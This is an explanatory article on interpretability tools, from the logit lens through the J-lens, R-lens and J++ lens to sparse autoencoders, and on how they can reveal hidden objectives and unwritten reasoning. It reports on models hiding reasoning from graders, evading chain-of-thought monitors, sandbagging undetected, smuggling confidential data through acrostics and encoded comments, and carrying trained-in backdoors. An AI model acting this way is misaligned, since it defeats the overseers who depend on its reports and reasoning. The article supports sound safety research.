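# Reading a language model's internals with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders: what the tools show about hidden goals and unspoken reasoning

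## What there is to read inside a language model, and why outputs may not be enough

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. To make each prediction, it computes an enormous number of intermediate values. Engineers can record all of these values, but people can't understand them in raw form. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make them readable. Two of its best-known tools are the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate state into a ranked list of words, and the sparse autoencoder, which splits that state into labelled components. Safety testers are interested in both because a model may hold information, take a reasoning step or pursue an aim that never appears in its output.

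### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. Suppose a user types "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is". The model's software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word like "capital" is one token, while a rarer name may take two or three. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers that it learned for that token during training.

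The vectors now pass through the layers, often several dozen of them. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds something to it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ+1) is what the next layer contributes. Part of that contribution comes from attention, which copies information forward from earlier positions, and the rest comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token, and interpretability tools read these activations.

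*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that, at the first layer, a position's vector holds hardly any information beyond which token is there. So the vector at the final "is" starts out much the same whatever the sentence is about. By the last layer, it has to lead the model to predict "Lima". One plausible route is that the middle layers connect the tokens of "Machu Picchu" with Peru, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Attention would then carry this information to the final position, where later layers would combine it with the request for a capital.

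To get a prediction, the model rescales the last activation and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over every token j

If the vocabulary held only "Lima", "Cusco" and "Peru", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

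A logit has a geometric meaning that matters for everything that follows. Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the space of activations, and the logit for "Lima" is large when the activation points strongly along the "Lima" row. Researchers extend the idea to concepts that are not single words. They treat an activation as a sum of simpler vectors:

h ≈ a(1)·d(1) + a(2)·d(2) + …

Each d is the direction for some concept, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. *Verbalizable Representations* gives examples of concepts such as the part of speech of the current word, the Golden Gate Bridge, and the awareness of being in an evaluation. This picture is a working assumption with a good deal of experimental support, but nobody has shown that it covers everything a model computes. Where it holds, one can measure whether Peru played a part in the answer by finding the Peru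 direction and checking how large its coefficient is.

A language model can compute a lot that never appears in its output. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 activation values per layer produces 480,000 values for every token, while the user sees only one word.

### Three things a model may leave unsaid

The simplest case is a secret fact, such as an unpublished sales figure that a company's assistant has in its instructions and has been told not to reveal. The fact is specific, and the obvious time to look for it is when a question touches on it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can also be a fact of this sort. It may appear in the output or the written reasoning, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that it may be visible only in the model's internals.

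An unwritten step of reasoning is different, since it need not be secret. "Peru" in the example above is one such step, and the model would supply it at once if asked. Most unwritten steps are probably this ordinary, but some are not. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reasoned internally about how to obscure its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, the space where it writes out its thinking.

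A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. To study such aims, researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. *Verbalizable Representations* uses two, one of which learned to cater to the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. An aim like this appears as a slight tendency across many answers, each of which also has an innocent explanation. When a prompt gives the model no opportunity to act on the aim, the activations may contain no trace of it.

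Success with one of these does not carry over to the others. If a tool recovers the assistant's sales figure, we learn what the model was withholding but not why, though the most likely reason is that it was instructed to. A reasoning step about getting past a grader is equally consistent with a lasting disposition to deceive and a narrow habit of getting tasks marked as complete. To tell these apart, an investigator has to predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried yet. Conversely, someone who knows that a model caters to reward models may still not know how it arrived at a particular sentence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, treats "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" as separate capabilities. That seems right, because a model could do long sums without writing anything down and still fail to keep a password secret.

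### What answers and written reasoning can miss

The easiest way to check for a hidden objective is to ask the model, but a model that has one can give exactly the same denial as a model that doesn't. A denial may even be sincere but wrong, since a model may not be able to report accurately on its own computation.

Many current models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering, which gives a supervisor more to examine than the answer alone. A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should monitor this text for intent to misbehave. They also warned that monitoring misses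 some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

How much a monitor misses when it reads a model's written reasoning depends on how well the model can control what it writes there when asked, and on how much it can do without writing any reasoning. Both abilities grew quickly in 2026.

In March 2026, models seemed reassuringly bad at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests that pair an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of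 them, Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%.

In one example, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its reasoning with a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. Recall needs little reasoning, so this is fairly easy to do. A physics problem about decaying particles is harder to dismiss. The models were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout. All three solved the problem, but only Astra followed the instruction, working through the algebra in alternating case.

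The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without a written chain of thought. It reported each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data and inflated its result. It also did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. Even so, a model that solves problems that take a person half an hour could be doing a fair amount of reasoning that it doesn't write down.

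OpenAI then directly measured monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer what a model did. A second model, the monitor, sees part of the record and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed among longer chains of thought, except in two test environments. In those, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning offered a justification that looked independent, so someone reading the reasoning would attribute the answer to the wrong cause.

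A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it was doing. In a test where both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, Sol used acrostics and image captions, while Astra put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. When the monitor saw the full record, it again generally did worse on Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

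OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model gives some reasons to be less alarmed. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that push the model to evade, and Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of steganography, which here means hiding the reasoning a task depends on inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that holds, a scheme that needs long deliberation should still leave something to read. But a model can keep a fact secret, or have its answers biased by an objective, without any deliberation, so neither has to appear in what it writes.

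### Why written reasoning is getting less informative

Training directly on a model's chain of thought can make it a less reliable record of what the model does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns the training score without doing the task as intended. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related vocabulary fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the training pressure caused the drop.

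Developers can do this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* examines several such mistakes at Anthropic. It raises the concern that misleading reasoning could cause evaluators to mistake deliberate bad behaviour for error, and that later models could also learn to reason misleadingly if their training starts from the reasoning of earlier ones. However, it notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on chains of thought.

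OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's control over its written reasoning still rose during reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the trend to ordinary progress. Lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

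draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all frontier labs to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link is general, no lab escapes it by being careful with its training signal. Anthropic watches for at least part of the problem: the section list in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, includes control over the chain of thought alongside "evasive abilities".

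The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three model organisms they tested, whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor by compression, training against a monitor, or training on invented documents. This is encouraging, but repairing damage that researchers caused on purpose is probably easier than preventing a decline that arises as a side effect of better prediction.

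### Tools that look past the words

Asking questions and reading chains of thought are black-box methods because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the model's activations. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

The most basic white-box tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property. For the Machu Picchu prompt, they might collect activations from sentences about Peru and sentences about other things, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. A probe can detect only properties that researchers thought to label. It can also detect information that is in the activation but doesn't affect the answer.

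To check for that, researchers change the model's activations and observe its output. Steering means adding a direction to an activation. For example, researchers might add the direction for Japan, perhaps while subtracting the one for Peru, and see whether the model now outputs "Tokyo". Ablation means removing a direction. If the model still outputs "Lima" without the Peru direction, then either it computed the answer another way or the direction never represented Peru.

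## The logit lens and its corrected versions

The logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary at once, using a matrix the model already contains. Unlike a probe for Peru, it can help someone who doesn't already suspect that Peru matters. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Later lenses also produce a ranked list of words, but correct for the original's errors on earlier layers.

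### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix W, which the model itself uses only on the last layer's activation, and applies it to an earlier one:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here norm is the same rescaling the model applies to its last activation. For the Machu Picchu prompt, a researcher would apply the lens at the final "is" after every layer and look for a stretch of layers where "Peru" ranks near the top before "Lima" replaces it.

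This can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so the last activation is the intermediate one plus everything that later layers contribute:

h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L)

The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the rest. This is a fair approximation if the later contributions are small or mostly strengthen what is already there. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training might produce such contributions. A layer with nothing useful to add can add zero, so concepts tend to stay where they are unless moving them is useful. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, a single change of size 4 has a penalty of 16, while four changes of size 1 have a total penalty of 4.

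The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When nostalgebraist ran the lens on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Slightly later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates. The wrong guesses along the way often made some sense. After "aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model's final prediction, "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", although the model finally predicted a comma.

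One of nostalgebraist's examples shows how the lens can miss information. The text repeats a phrase about what people mean when they say "plasma" and stops just before the word's second appearance. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction there only in the very last layers. The model had presumably kept the information at the first "plasma", where the word ranked strikingly high through the layers, and copied it to the final position late. Anyone who read only the middle layers at the final position would have concluded that the model had not detected the repetition.

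### When layers store concepts differently

The logit lens could fail on a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2. As nostalgebraist pointed out, if each layer rotated the previous layer's activation before working on it, all the information would survive but would no longer line up with the unembedding matrix.

To see what goes wrong, suppose activations have two numbers instead of several thousand, the vocabulary has three words, and there is no normalisation. At some middle layer the activation is (0.5, 1.5). To get a word's logit, the lens multiplies each number by the matching number in that word's row and adds the results. The row for "Paris" is (2, 0), so its logit is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 1.

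| Word | Row of W | Logit from (0.5, 1.5) | Probability | Logit from (1.5, 0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 1 | 9% | 3 | 67% |
| Rome | (0, 2) | 3 | 67% | 1 | 9% |
| France | (1, 1) | 2 | 24% | 2 | 24% |

The logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of about 67% at the middle layer. But suppose that this layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer, and that the layers in between swap them. They can do this by adding (1, −1), which turns (0.5, 1.5) into (1.5, 0.5). The model then outputs "Paris", and it never favoured "Rome". A researcher who corrects for the swap gets "Paris" with 67% from the middle layer too.

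Representational drift means that the same concept lies along different directions at different layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured it in Pythia 12B, an open model, by comparing the covariance of activations (how they vary together) between every pair of layers. After they removed two outlier dimensions that had dominated the comparison, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart.

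The logit lens barely works on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction was often just the input token at that position. GPT-2's early layers, by contrast, almost never resembled the input, so the same logit lens output can mean different things in different models.

The logit lens is biased even where it gives sensible words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's own averages. The gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same gap between Pythia 12B and Pythia 160M, which has about a seventy-fifth as many parameters, is 0.0068 bits. The lens may therefore rank certain words highly on almost any text, so a suspicious word is weak evidence until someone checks how often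 it appears on unrelated prompts.

### The tuned lens and its shortcut

To correct for drift, Belrose and colleagues learned a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) can rotate, swap or stretch the activation's coordinates. The vector b(ℓ) represents the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens treats as zero. In the toy case, the correct A swaps the two numbers and the correct b is zero.

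To find A and b, the researchers ran the model on ordinary text and adjusted the map until the lens's distribution q came as close as possible to the model's final distribution p. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

In the toy case, this is about 1.66 bits for the uncorrected lens and zero once A performs the swap. The method needs no human labels and does not change the model's weights.

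On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and with far less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, so users may not need a new lens for every fine-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of readouts across layers to detect prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions), often with near-perfect accuracy.

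However, someone looking for unspoken reasoning wants the steps that came before the model's output, and the tuned lens is not trained to show those. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of their prompts had the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The plain logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but in layers before the 58% mark it gave only fragments such as "vah".

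The tuned lens can skip ahead like this because early activations carry hints about what sort of word is coming, and the lens learns to predict the most likely word of that sort. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the earliest layers the learned matrix was nearly the identity, which changes nothing, and that the improvement over the logit lens came almost entirely from b. Since b is the same for every input, that improvement contained no information about the prompt. They concluded that the tuned lens, which was meant to replace the logit lens, is less useful for inspecting intermediate steps.

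### The Jacobian lens

The same team's alternative, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts from the effect that an activation has on the model's later states, and makes no attempt to match the next word. Suppose a researcher nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The remaining layers carry the nudge forward to the last layer, both at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′:

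change in h(L, t′) ≈ [∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

In the toy case, the middle activation is (x, y) and the later layers add (y − x, x − y), which for (0.5, 1.5) is the (1, −1) from before. The Jacobian of that addition has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The residual stream also carries the original activation forward unchanged, which contributes the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of the two matrices has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two numbers. The full Jacobian therefore recovers the correction without being fitted to the model's output.

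A real Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues took an average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

They used one thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's pretraining data. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity, which means assuming that the later layers leave every activation unchanged.

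The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the concept the activation holds and how that prompt uses it. In the Machu Picchu prompt, strengthening the Peru direction raises the logit of "Lima" because the question is about a capital. In a question about money it would raise "sol", and in one about language, "Spanish". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Peru direction adds 3 to the logit of "Lima" in 2% of contexts and nothing in the others, while it adds 0.5 to the logit of "Peru" in 40% of contexts. "Lima" gets the larger increase on the capital question (3 against 0.5), but "Peru" gets the larger average increase over all contexts (0.2 against 0.06). Averaging mostly removes the effects that depend on the question and leaves the concept's own name. Including later positions helps for a related reason, since a model may hold a concept that it isn't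 about to mention but might well mention a few sentences later.

The J-lens also gives a direction for every token at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that, apart from a rescaling, a token's logit is the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector, the token's row of W multiplied by J. In the toy case, the vector for "Paris" at the middle layer is (0, 2). The logit lens would use (2, 0), which is the direction for "Rome" at that layer, so using it to ablate "Paris" would remove "Rome" instead.

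Errors of this kind probably explain part of what Gurnee and colleagues found when they used each lens to intervene on a model. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, ablating the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one concept for another also worked more often with the J-lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the two older lenses as mainly decoding tools, with little use for intervention.

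To test how well each lens reads intermediate concepts, the team assembled six kinds of prompt for which those concepts were known, including misspelled words, rhymes that the model had to plan, and arithmetic. The J-lens recovered the concepts best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a large lead on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on rhymes or on short passages that evoke an unnamed idea. But it was the best at predicting the model's next token, while the J-lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens.

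Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, though researchers can batch these passes. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on only ten prompts outperformed the other two lenses. Once the lens is fitted, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, which is little enough computation to run on large numbers of transcripts.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a contrary result on a far smaller model. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, and in the first seven it ranked the correct answer in the thousands or worse. Refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues would expect the J-lens to predict the answer poorly, but it also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better. Small models may have less of the structure that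 the J-lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they don't know how their findings change with size. Until someone settles this, good results on Claude are weak grounds for trusting a J-lens on a small open model.

### The first third of the network

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Its readouts are mostly noise before that range and show little but the next token after it. Other researchers now choose their layers accordingly. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, took its readings at two-thirds of the depth in every model, and a sweep across all layers confirmed that the middle-to-late ones worked best.

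The noise in early layers has two possible explanations. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could put into words, or it may have formed them in a way the lens can't read. For safety work, a noisy readout is reassuring only if the first explanation is right.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to doubt the lens. The best linear prediction of the model's later final-layer activations, y, from an earlier activation, h, has slope Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹. The averaged Jacobian equals this slope exactly if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Real activations are not quite Gaussian, and the layers in between are not linear. Both departures introduce errors, and on the open model Qwen3-8B both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

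The result also makes the J-lens look more like the tuned lens than the contrast between causes and correlations suggests, since each approximates a best linear fit. But the proof assumes that later activations depend on only one earlier activation. In a transformer they also depend on activations at other positions, so an activation can predict an output without helping to cause it. The two lenses can then give different results, and the "Mars" example suggests that in practice they do.

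Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect that the J-lens averages. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a few hub positions that influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones. The remaining positions contribute mostly noise. Fitting the lens on only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

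### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two further revisions keep the J-lens's form, with one matrix per layer, and change how researchers estimate that matrix.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) introduces the R-lens, which changes the backward pass used to compute the Jacobian. This pass starts at the last layer and works backwards, multiplying together the derivatives of each layer. Errors build up, so they are largest at the earliest layers. The R-lens uses three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its causes. The first treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. The second does the same for the factor by which each feed-forward unit scales its input. The third splits credit equally between two values that the model multiplies together. If a gate multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, each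 value gets credit for the full 12 under ordinary derivatives, or 24 in total, but only 6 under the R-lens.

None of this changes the model's own computation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of fitted lenses, includes matched pairs of the two types from the same forward passes.

The R-lens often shows a concept at a much earlier layer than the J-lens does. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" at the top around layer 5, and the J-lens never ranked it in the top thousand.

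The R-lens no longer measures the true effect of a small change, so it needs separate evidence that its directions affect the model's output. On 30 multi-step questions, Blank and colleagues ablated each lens's direction for the unspoken step. Ablating the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit-lens direction on nearly every model. The exceptions were two smaller models when the team ablated only the first half of the layers. The R-lens was also no better than the J-lens at reading the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

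These results are strong evidence that early layers contain some content a model could put into words, and that the failure to read it was at least partly due to the lens. An auditor gains less from this than the examples suggest, because most of these concepts also appear later in the network, where the J-lens finds them. The R-lens is more useful for tracing when a concept first appears than for detecting whether it appears at all.

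The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced in October, uses the R-lens's backward pass and also deals with the noisy positions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the procedure. At each layer, an algorithm sorts activations into eight clusters by similarity and averages the Jacobian separately within each. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight:

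J++(ℓ) = w(1)·J(ℓ, 1) + … + w(8)·J(ℓ, 8)

The weights come from questions with a known unspoken step. For example, for "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a good lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or even negative weights. A last step filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds such steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present this as preliminary work. A drawback is that the lens now depends on labelled examples. Its weights suit short factual puzzles and may not be the best for something vaguer, such as an intention.

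Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on), then used several lenses to turn the resulting weight changes into words. The J++ lens ranked words related to the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens was a mixed improvement over the logit lens, partly because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++ lens also gave mixed results when they decoded differences in activations instead of weights, so its advantage depends on the input.

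### Concepts that are not single tokens

Every lens described so far can show only individual tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude, so the J-lens can at best show "black". A concept such as prompt injection appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Extending the method to multi-token words is awkward because the probability that a model outputs a word's second token depends on whether it has already output the first.

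Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on 126 questions whose unspoken steps were words of one to four tokens. It did well on single-token words but got sharply worse as the number of tokens increased. Averaging the scores of a word's separate tokens did not help.

They also tried a replacement, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The team averaged the model's activations at those stopping points, subtracted the average for all the other words, and rescaled the result to give less weight to dimensions that always vary a lot. This gives one direction per word, however many tokens the word has, and accuracy stayed roughly constant as words got longer. But a template captures only a correlation between the model's activations and the word it is about to say, and the template lens sometimes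 skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, so an auditor could miss a concept that isn't on the list.

Even with a larger vocabulary, a lens would still produce only a list of words, without stating how they are related. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the reader can guess the relation. A list containing "reward" and "bias", which the J-lens showed in a model trained to exploit its graders, is more ambiguous. The model might be pursuing a biased reward, or it might be thinking about biased rewards because the user brought them up.

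## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A lens describes an activation using the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions from the activations, so a direction can stand for something that no single token names, such as sarcasm or a mistake in code. It has to learn these directions because the obvious units to read, the individual numbers inside a model, rarely have one meaning each.

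### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward block, and its output is a single number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high value doesn't show which of the four is present. The individual numbers in the residual stream are no easier to interpret. Since a model can work equally well with rotated activations, there is no reason for any one number to match a concept.

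One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, concepts interfere: an active concept also registers slightly along the directions of others. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most texts.

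In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

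The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept with strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the concept that is present remains. But if the concepts on either side of a third are both present, the absent third has a reading of 0.62, while the two present ones have readings of only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, the network would detect the absent concept and miss the two present ones. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

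Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. A model with few neurons can predict text better if one neuron covers two concepts roughly than if it covers one precisely and ignores the other. So the team left the model unchanged and looked for the directions after training.

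### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

To train an SAE, researchers run a model on a large amount of text and collect its activations at one layer. The SAE is a separate small network with two parts. Its encoder turns an activation h into one number for each of M features:

f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · h + c(i))

The vector e(i) and the offset c(i) are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers:

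ĥ = b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + … + f(M)·d(M)

Each d(i) is the direction of one feature, f(i) is that feature's strength, and b is a fixed offset. M is usually many times larger than the number of values in the activation, but for any given token almost all of the strengths should be zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(M))

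The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, such a large dictionary could rebuild the same activation in countless ways, most of them using many features.

Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. Researchers close this loophole by fixing each direction's length at 1, or by multiplying each strength by its direction's length when computing the penalty.

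The main advantage of an SAE over a probe is that researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for. But the SAE's loss doesn't depend on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature could therefore reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's computation. To find out whether it does play a part, researchers have to intervene on the model, as they do with a probe.

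### A toy case with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is currently (3, 4). The first axis stands for "reward" and the second for "bias". An SAE could rebuild this activation exactly in two ways:

| Features in use | Strengths | Rebuilt activation | L1 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 4 | (3, 4) | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | 5 |

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the penalty decides, and training favours the single combined feature.

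The combined feature may or may not be a mistake, and the loss is the same either way. If the model's later layers treat "biased reward" as one idea, the combined feature describes the model better than two separate ones would. If the later layers use the two numbers independently, and the numbers merely occur together in the training text, the combined feature represents a concept the model doesn't have.

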